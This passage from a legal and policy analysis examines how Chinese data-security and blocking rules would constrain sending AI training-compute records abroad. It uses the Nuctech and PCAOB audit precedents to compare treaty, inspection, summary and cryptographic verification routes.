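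The order's discussion of approval is the most useful part for a compute provider. A provider that asked MIIT for permission and received a written refusal would have better evidence than Nuctech had, but it might still lose, given what the court said about companies that choose to operate in Europe.

The order decided only whether to suspend the inspection, so its views on Chinese law are provisional. The EU's highest court rejected Nuctech's appeal in March 2025 because the company had not shown urgency (MLex's *Nuctech loses interim case at EU Court of Justice against subsidy raid*, 2025). The main case was heard in April 2026 and was still undecided in mid-2026 (Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, 2026). At that hearing, Nuctech said it had given EU officials digital information "under duress", despite the risk of breaking China's data security law (MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech's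 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*).

American courts have a longer record with foreign laws of this type. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) describes the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, in which a French manufacturer, after one of its planes crashed in Iowa, argued that French law barred it from handing over documents held in France. The Supreme Court ruled that such a law does not remove an American court's power to order disclosure, but that judges should weigh both countries' interests. Geopolitechs finds that in practice judges have overwhelmingly favoured the American interest. Because *Aérospatiale* concerned French law, it only suggests how an American judge might treat Article 36.

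If a company refuses a demand, the authority may also make unfavourable assumptions about the missing data. Geopolitechs describes an EU subsidy investigation of Chinese paper producers in 2010 and 2011, in which Chinese banks withheld loan files because of confidentiality rules. The Commission used much higher interest rates from elsewhere, including rates for lower-rated companies in Taiwan, and concluded that the producers had received cheap loans. The producers challenged the result in court and lost.

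The same method would be damaging in the hypothetical case. If China withheld the job log and an inspector assumed that the accelerators had run at full speed, the run would appear to exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even though it had stayed below it.

Fines alone would push many companies towards obeying the foreign authority. Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a company that hinders an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*. For a cloud company with a yearly turnover of 10 billion yuan, that is up to 100 million yuan plus about 1.4 million yuan a day. The daily penalties for four days of delay could exceed the highest Chinese fine under Article 36. But a company that earns most of its money in China would care much more about losing its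 Chinese licence.

### China's 2026 rules against foreign demands

In April 2026 the State Council issued Decree 835, which has 20 articles. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the decree covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm the interests of China or its citizens and organisations. The Ministry of Justice can declare that a particular foreign demand is such a measure. In deciding, it also considers whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it wants to regulate. After a declaration, nobody may comply with the demand or help others comply.

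Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026) translates the whole decree. Companies that defy a prohibition order can face fines, trade restrictions and limits on their data transfers. A Chinese company can also sue anyone who harms its lawful rights by complying with the foreign demand, so the developer in the invented case could sue its cloud provider for giving the developer's job log to a foreign agency. Chinese ministries can list a foreign organisation that takes part in such a measure and forbid Chinese companies to send it data.

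The Ministry of Justice first used the decree on 15 May 2026, against the EU's demands for Nuctech's data in China. The Ministry of Commerce had issued its own first blocking order a week earlier (Squire Patton Boggs, *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*, 2026). A second declaration, on 19 August, concerned an EU investigation of the Chinese online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German retailer Ceconomy.

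Each declaration names one investigation, so neither bans compute reporting. The official reasons suggest what kind of request would provoke another declaration. In the Nuctech case, MOFCOM objected that the EU had demanded a large amount of unrelated information held in China, some of it from banks. In the JD.com case, the Ministry of Justice complained about what Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) calls "extensive and unnecessary information". Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports that MOFCOM again said the EU had sought unrelated details from Chinese banks.

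A foreign demand for the files of all 30,000 customers would invite the same complaint, while one limited to the 40 largest would be easier to defend, at least on breadth. The connection to the foreign state also matters. If a developer trained a model in China and sold it only there, a foreign government would have little basis under the decree's test for demanding even a few of the records.

The declarations have changed what a company can tell a foreign court. Before May 2026, Nuctech had to argue from the general wording of Chinese laws, but now it can produce an official ban on complying with this particular demand. Geopolitechs thinks the EU is unlikely to back down, and Mei notes that EU law gives companies no defence when a foreign government forbids them to comply. Mei also considers Chinese enforcement largely symbolic against European companies with no assets in China. Most Chinese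 cloud groups with European subsidiaries, however, have substantial assets there.

A Chinese citizen or organisation can apply to the Ministry of Justice for an exemption, which would cover only a specified scope of compliance. A Dutch subsidiary might not qualify as a Chinese organisation, though its parent could apply. An exemption would not necessarily replace approval under Article 36, since Decree 835 leaves other rules on data security and judicial assistance in force.

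Decree 834, a companion decree on supply chains, could affect hardware inventories, because a list of chips by maker and serial number is partly supply-chain information. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reads Article 13 of the decree as making the collection of such information unlawful only where another Chinese rule already forbids it, but expects closer scrutiny of anyone who gathers data in China to satisfy a foreign law.

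In September 2026 a vice minister of justice said the ministry would coordinate work on laws about international judicial assistance in civil and commercial matters (Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026)). Such laws might give foreign courts a clearer route to evidence in private lawsuits. An AI regulator's demand for training records is not a civil or commercial matter, so the current rules would probably still apply to it.

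### Training records for the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act already requires something close to a training-run declaration. A developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The documentation must include the computation used in training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

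This duty does not apply to many Chinese models because their developers release them openly. The Act exempts models under a free and open licence unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented run used 8.3×10²⁴ FLOP, so an open release would be exempt. If the same cluster had run for 73 days instead of 60, the run would have exceeded that threshold, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, without waiting for a request.

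The AI Office very likely counts as a law enforcement body under Chinese law. It can demand documents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. A request for one developer's documentation would therefore seem to require Chinese approval if the documents were in China. The two-week notification looks more like a routine filing, although the developer also sends it to the AI Office.

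The Act also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation. A developer might send the copy to a representative in Dublin before anyone asks for it. The declaration is probably general data, so the ordinary export rules allow this. When the AI Office later requests the copy, the representative hands over a document already stored in Ireland. On a literal reading, nobody in China has provided anything to a foreign authority. But the copy is in Dublin only so that European officials can obtain it, so this is a clear example of the indirect disclosure that Gleiss Lutz considers unsettled.

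No Chinese developer appears to have publicly reported giving the AI Office a training-compute figure. Neither the developers nor the Chinese government appear to have cited Articles 36 or 41 against the Act. This silence is weak evidence of how they read the articles, because the documentation is confidential and the Commission's power to fine is only a few months old.

Some Chinese developers publish comparable figures themselves. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave a total of about 2.8 million accelerator-hours for training. Beijing would have little reason to stop a company from giving the AI Office a figure that is already public. Unpublished figures for a larger model would be more sensitive.

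If Beijing did object, the EU would probably give the same answer it gave Nuctech. Junck, Simon and colleagues, lawyers writing for a New York University blog, think the 2024 order has implications for other EU enforcement regimes. But China would have a weaker complaint than it had about Nuctech's mailboxes, because the AI Act's documentation concerns a product sold in Europe and the compute part is only a few figures.

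## How an international agreement could obtain the records

Even if China joined a reporting agreement and intended to comply, cloud providers and developers would still hold the records, and a company that sent them abroad without the approvals Chinese law requires would risk a fine. Negotiators could deal with this in five ways, and could combine them.

| Route | Chinese approvals that probably remain | What other members could check |
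|---|---|---|
| Treaty clause overriding domestic rules | None for the records it names, all of them for anything else | The records themselves |
| Ministry collects and forwards reports | The ministry's own decision, plus the secrecy authorities' for secret material | Only what the ministry forwards |
| Summaries and totals | None for published figures, a security assessment for some unpublished ones | Rough consistency with other evidence |
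| Inspection inside China | Permission for the inspectors and for any notes they take home | Original records and hardware at the sites they visit |
| Cryptographic methods | Probably no security assessment for a well-designed code or proof | One specific claim, if the measurements behind it are sound |

### A treaty clause that overrides domestic rules

Under a clause in Shanghai's 2024 negative list, if a treaty that China had joined differed from domestic law, the treaty applied, except for any provisions that China had formally declined to accept. But the list did not cover cloud providers, and the 2026 edition dropped the clause. In any case, a city's list could not give treaties a legal rank that they lacked nationally.

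Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, a treaty that departs from Chinese statutes needs ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Standing Committee also passed the Data Security Law, so a ratified treaty would have a strong claim to prevail over that law. However, Article 31 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law forbids applying a treaty in a way that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official who thought a record was important data could use nearly the same reasoning to argue that Article 31 bars its transfer.

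A clause giving the treaty precedence over domestic law helps only where the two conflict. If the treaty only required members to report training runs, a Chinese developer could comply with both by passing the security assessment and then reporting. To exempt the records from the assessment, the treaty would have to name them and state that companies may send them without one. An understanding between two regulators would be quicker to negotiate but would have a weaker legal basis for overriding a statute.

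Other members would gain most from this route, since they would receive the original records. China would probably resist it for the same reason, or at least exclude the most sensitive material. Shanghai's list excluded core data from the shipping transfers it permitted, and Chinese negotiators might ask for a similar exclusion.

### A ministry that collects and forwards the reports

Under this arrangement, companies would report to MIIT, and MIIT would send reports abroad. Companies would no longer need their own security assessments, since reporting to MIIT is not an outbound transfer. The CAC's measures are written for companies and do not explain how a ministry acting under a treaty would apply for an assessment. The government would probably settle that internally. MIIT would still need the secrecy authorities' agreement if the combined reports amounted to a state secret.

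Other members would see only MIIT's version of the records, so they could not tell from the reports alone if it had left out a large run. The treaty could reduce this risk by letting inspectors compare a random sample of providers' own records with what MIIT had forwarded.

In the invented case, 40 of the provider's customers exceed the reporting threshold. If MIIT concealed two of them and inspectors checked ten of the 40 at random each quarter, the inspectors would have a 44% chance of finding at least one concealed customer in a given quarter and about a 90% chance over a year. They would have to draw the sample from the provider's billing records, because a sample drawn from MIIT's reports could not include a customer MIIT had left out.

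### How American inspectors obtained Chinese audit papers

The closest precedent for forwarding records through a ministry concerns audit papers, the files where an accounting firm keeps the evidence for its audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it could not do so properly in China.

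The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) says the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted access to audit papers in 2009, citing national security. Under its rules, either Chinese regulators had to lead on-site inspections or foreign regulators had to rely on Chinese findings. According to Han Kun, a 2013 memorandum allowed Chinese authorities to hand over audit papers that contained no state secrets. A pilot inspection followed, but the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board judged the access it received insufficient. In 2020 the CSRC cited this pilot and its own later offers of joint inspections as evidence that China had cooperated.

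Article 177 of China's Securities Law also bars foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China. It requires official consent before anyone sends documents about securities business out of China, much as Article 36 of the Data Security Law does for data sought by foreign enforcement bodies.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion, traded on US exchanges. American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on 26 August 2022.

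The American and Chinese regulators have not published the text of their agreement on audit inspections, and they described it differently. American officials emphasised that the PCAOB could choose any audit, read complete audit papers and question staff directly. The CSRC emphasised that the papers would come through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. The agreement included a "view only" procedure for personal information and other restricted data, but according to Han Kun's summary of the American statements, the PCAOB could keep even restricted data if it needed the data to support its findings.

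Much of the screening happened before the auditors wrote anything. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) explains that the CSRC made the listed companies primarily responsible for protecting sensitive information. They would have to decide what was secret before giving information to their auditors. According to the Chinese lawyer Li Shoushuang, the American official Y.J. Fischer suggested in May 2022 that some of the most sensitive companies could also leave the US market. That August, two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina and four other state-owned companies announced that they would delist from New York.

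The PCAOB then tested the agreement. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB deliberately included types of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. Chinese authorities gave the inspectors thousands of unredacted pages and transferred the requested documents in two batches, both on time. Since Hong Kong counts as abroad under the data rules, any mainland papers that the inspectors read there had already been exported.

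In December 2022 the PCAOB declared that it had complete access, which lifted the immediate threat of delisting. It published inspection reports in 2023 that found deficiencies, and penalised three KPMG China partners in 2024, according to headlines in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). In February 2026 the head of the US securities regulator said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026).

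The inspections have nevertheless continued. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman became the first head of the agency to visit mainland China, where he watched his inspectors work in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement.

### Where the comparison with audit papers fails

The Chinese companies needed American investors, and the United States could bar those companies from its markets. The PCAOB's chair at the time said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). But Chinese AI developers can train and sell models without a New York listing. Their reliance on foreign chips might provide some leverage, but that leverage would shrink as Chinese chips improved.

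An AI agreement also could not let sensitive participants leave. American investors no longer need a state-owned oil company's audit papers once it delists, but other members of a compute agreement would still worry about a military cluster that left. A sample of eight audits can show whether an accounting firm works carefully, but inspectors could rule out a forbidden training run only with an account of all the large clusters.

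The 2022 agreement was formally reciprocal, but American inspectors wanted access to Chinese auditors far more than Chinese inspectors wanted access to American ones. Under an AI agreement, China would presumably want to see American compute records as much as the United States would want to see Chinese ones, so it would have its own reason to make the exchange work.

### Summaries and totals in place of raw records

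A treaty could require quarterly totals, or a list of large runs that gives each run's computation as a range. Such reports would reveal much less than job logs, and MIIT could clear the totals for export by publishing them in China first.

Totals are poor at revealing individual runs, however. Suppose all of the 788 EFLOPS of AI computing power that CCSA reported ran at 40% of full speed for 60 days. The total would be:

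788×10¹⁸ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP

If MIIT rounded that figure to the nearest whole percent, the error could be as large as 8.2×10²⁴ FLOP. The invented run used 8.3×10²⁴ FLOP, so rounding could hide almost all of it. Other members could compare the total with electricity use or chip shipments, which might expose a very large discrepancy but not one run of this size.

A list of runs would be more useful, because inspectors could choose entries and ask for the evidence behind them. But that evidence would be the same logs and inventories that the summary was meant to keep in China, so this approach would require some inspection.

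### Inspection inside China

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. In their low-tech version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who work alongside its own nuclear authorities. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, several Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues, without prompting, that they supported a standard for AI safety evaluation modelled on that agency.

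Keeping the files in China would not rule out every approval requirement. Access from abroad counts as an export, and an official could argue that a Geneva inspectorate is accessing the files from abroad even when its employee views them in Shanghai. For a supervised visit, it seems more natural to say that no data have left China. But Article 36 could still require approval if the inspectorate counted as a foreign enforcement body, because that article covers providing data, not just moving them.

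The inspectors also have to report their findings to the members. Carrying a notebook of utilisation figures out of China would be an export, just as emailing them would. A statement that one site had carried out no run above 10²⁵ FLOP would reveal far less, and Chinese officials could approve its exact form in advance. A live camera feed to Geneva would continuously send footage of the inside of a data centre out of China, but inspectors could instead leave the recordings in the country and watch them on their next visit.

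Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the verification methods closest to being ready, since they need no new technology. In China, however, an engineer who answered an inspector's questions about a training run could personally break data or secrecy law. Staff would therefore need permission in advance under the treaty, and even then they might say little if Chinese officials sat in the room, as the CSRC expected to do in audit interviews. A whistleblower who reported in secret would not have that permission.

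Inspectors could compare logs with the machines and serial numbers at the sites they visited, which no written report allows. Other members would have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. They might accept that more readily if the inspection team included their own nationals.

### Whether a hash or proof would be an export of important data

Cryptography could let inspectors check a claim without seeing the record behind it. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash alone. The developer in the invented case could send Geneva a hash of its job log when the run ended and keep the log in China. Inspectors who visited a year later could recalculate the hash from the log. A match would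 show that nobody had altered the log since the run ended, but not that the log was accurate to begin with.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the developer could prove that the computation in its log totaled less than 10²⁵ FLOP without disclosing the exact total, the duration or the number of accelerators.

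Sending a hash abroad is an outbound transfer, because the hash is itself data produced in China. It is probably not a transfer of important data, though, because a thief could learn nothing about a job from the hash of its long log. No Chinese authority appears to have ruled on this, so a developer would be wise to ask MIIT.

The answer changes if someone could guess the original record. If a provider hashed only the number of accelerators at a site, a foreign analyst could hash every number up to a million within seconds and find the one that matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping that number in China. Hashed identity numbers have the same weakness. A Chinese identity number contains a region code, a birth date, a three-digit serial number and a check digit, so anyone who knows the region and the birth date has at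 most 1,000 possibilities. Hashing a contact list therefore would not make it anonymous.

A proof reveals the statement it proves, so officials should grade it at least as strictly as a letter making the same claim. They might grade it more strictly, because a foreign government can't be sure that the letter is true. A proof that one commercial run stayed below a treaty limit would probably be general data, but a proof of China's total AI capacity could be important data even if it revealed no individual site. If the recipient were a foreign enforcement body, Article 36 would cover even a harmless hash.

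The larger problem is technical. A proof about a log is worthless if the log is false, so the chips or separate devices must first record usage accurately. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use. They warn that states could probably evade these methods until research has progressed substantially. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one kind of tamper-resistant processor could be designed and tested within two years and then added to existing chips.

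Inspectors could also rerun part of a training job on a computer cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. If the cluster were in Switzerland, the developer would have to export code and training data, which are more sensitive than the log. A jointly guarded cluster in China would avoid that export, but foreign members would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

### What a Chinese implementing rule could settle

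China could remove much of the legal uncertainty by issuing a domestic rule before the first reports were due. MIIT and the CAC could publish a reporting form and declare that a correctly completed form is general data. For a training run, the form might include the developer, the city, the month and a compute range such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would then know it could send the form abroad without a security assessment, even if the underlying log remained important data.

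This would fit a proposal that Graylin and colleagues heard at the Shanghai conference. Its supporters argued that countries can cooperate without harmonising their laws if they agree on common terms, reporting formats and thresholds.

More detailed records would need a standing approval, which is a single decision that applies to all providers and specifies the records, the recipient and the purpose. It could cover follow-up questions, such as a request for a reported run's utilisation figures, so that these would not need new applications. The rule could also release providers from confidentiality clauses in their customers' contracts.

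The audit dispute produced a comparable rule. The CSRC's April 2022 draft deleted the requirement for Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections, according to its explanatory note. Foreign regulators would instead work through an agreed cooperation mechanism, with Chinese help. Companies had to give their auditors a written description of any sensitive information they supplied. The CSRC issued the final version with the finance ministry and the national secrecy and archives authorities, and it took effect on 31 March 2023, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023). As many agencies would probably have to sign a rule on compute records, including MOFCOM if logs could reveal controlled technology.

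In *中美中概股审计合作中的数据安全研究*, Che Zhiyuan and Zuo Xiaodong (2023) proposed further safeguards for audit papers: applying in advance for access to documents, removing sensitive details, and keeping a whitelist for audits. For compute records, a whitelist could list the fields a provider may always send.

A ministry rule can grant approvals that the Data Security Law provides for, but it cannot abolish the law's requirements or declassify a state secret that belongs to another body. Ministries can also withdraw such a rule more easily than China could leave a treaty, so other members might want the rule's main terms written into the treaty itself.

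### Whether data law or political will is the real obstacle

The audit dispute is good evidence that Chinese law gives way when the leadership wants an agreement. The main change before the agreement was the threat of delisting. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both took effect in late 2021, so China's rules were stricter when it opened the audit papers than during most of the years it had refused. The old rule on Chinese-led inspections was still formally in force when American inspectors finished their work in November 2022, and China did not replace it until four months later.

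Some American officials had never accepted the legal objection. According to Li's summary of her May 2022 speech, Fischer called suspect any claim that national security material prevented auditors from handing over their papers. Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022) reports that the CSRC welcomed the PCAOB's declaration of complete access and said it hoped for "long-term and sustainable cooperation arrangements". Graylin and colleagues likewise identify distrust as the main constraint on AI cooperation. Their Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

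There is also evidence that the law matters in its own right. The Congressional Research Service warned in September 2022 that China's power to decide what was sensitive or secret could restrict what inspectors saw. Data law also shaped the agreement, most clearly in the separate procedure for personal information. After the inspections had succeeded, Che and Zuo still argued that the inspections left problems with storage, onward transfer and exports of important data. Zuo later helped to draft the national standard on data classification, so at least one person involved in writing China's data rules has raised such objections.

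The law is an obstacle for companies whatever the country's leaders think. Good diplomatic relations won't protect a cloud provider from a fine. It needs written approval or a published rule, and a local official who has neither will usually find it safer to refuse.

Whether China opens its records seems to depend on political will, while how quickly and in what form it does so depends largely on the law. That leaves a serious problem for a compute agreement, because inspectors may need a log within days, and China could delay it by citing a legal review without admitting that it had changed its mind about sharing records. The PCAOB guards against such delays by keeping the power to withdraw its finding of complete access at any time. The technical body of an AI agreement could have a similar power to declare that a country was withholding records, but members would have to agree beforehand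 on a penalty that both China and the United States would want to avoid.
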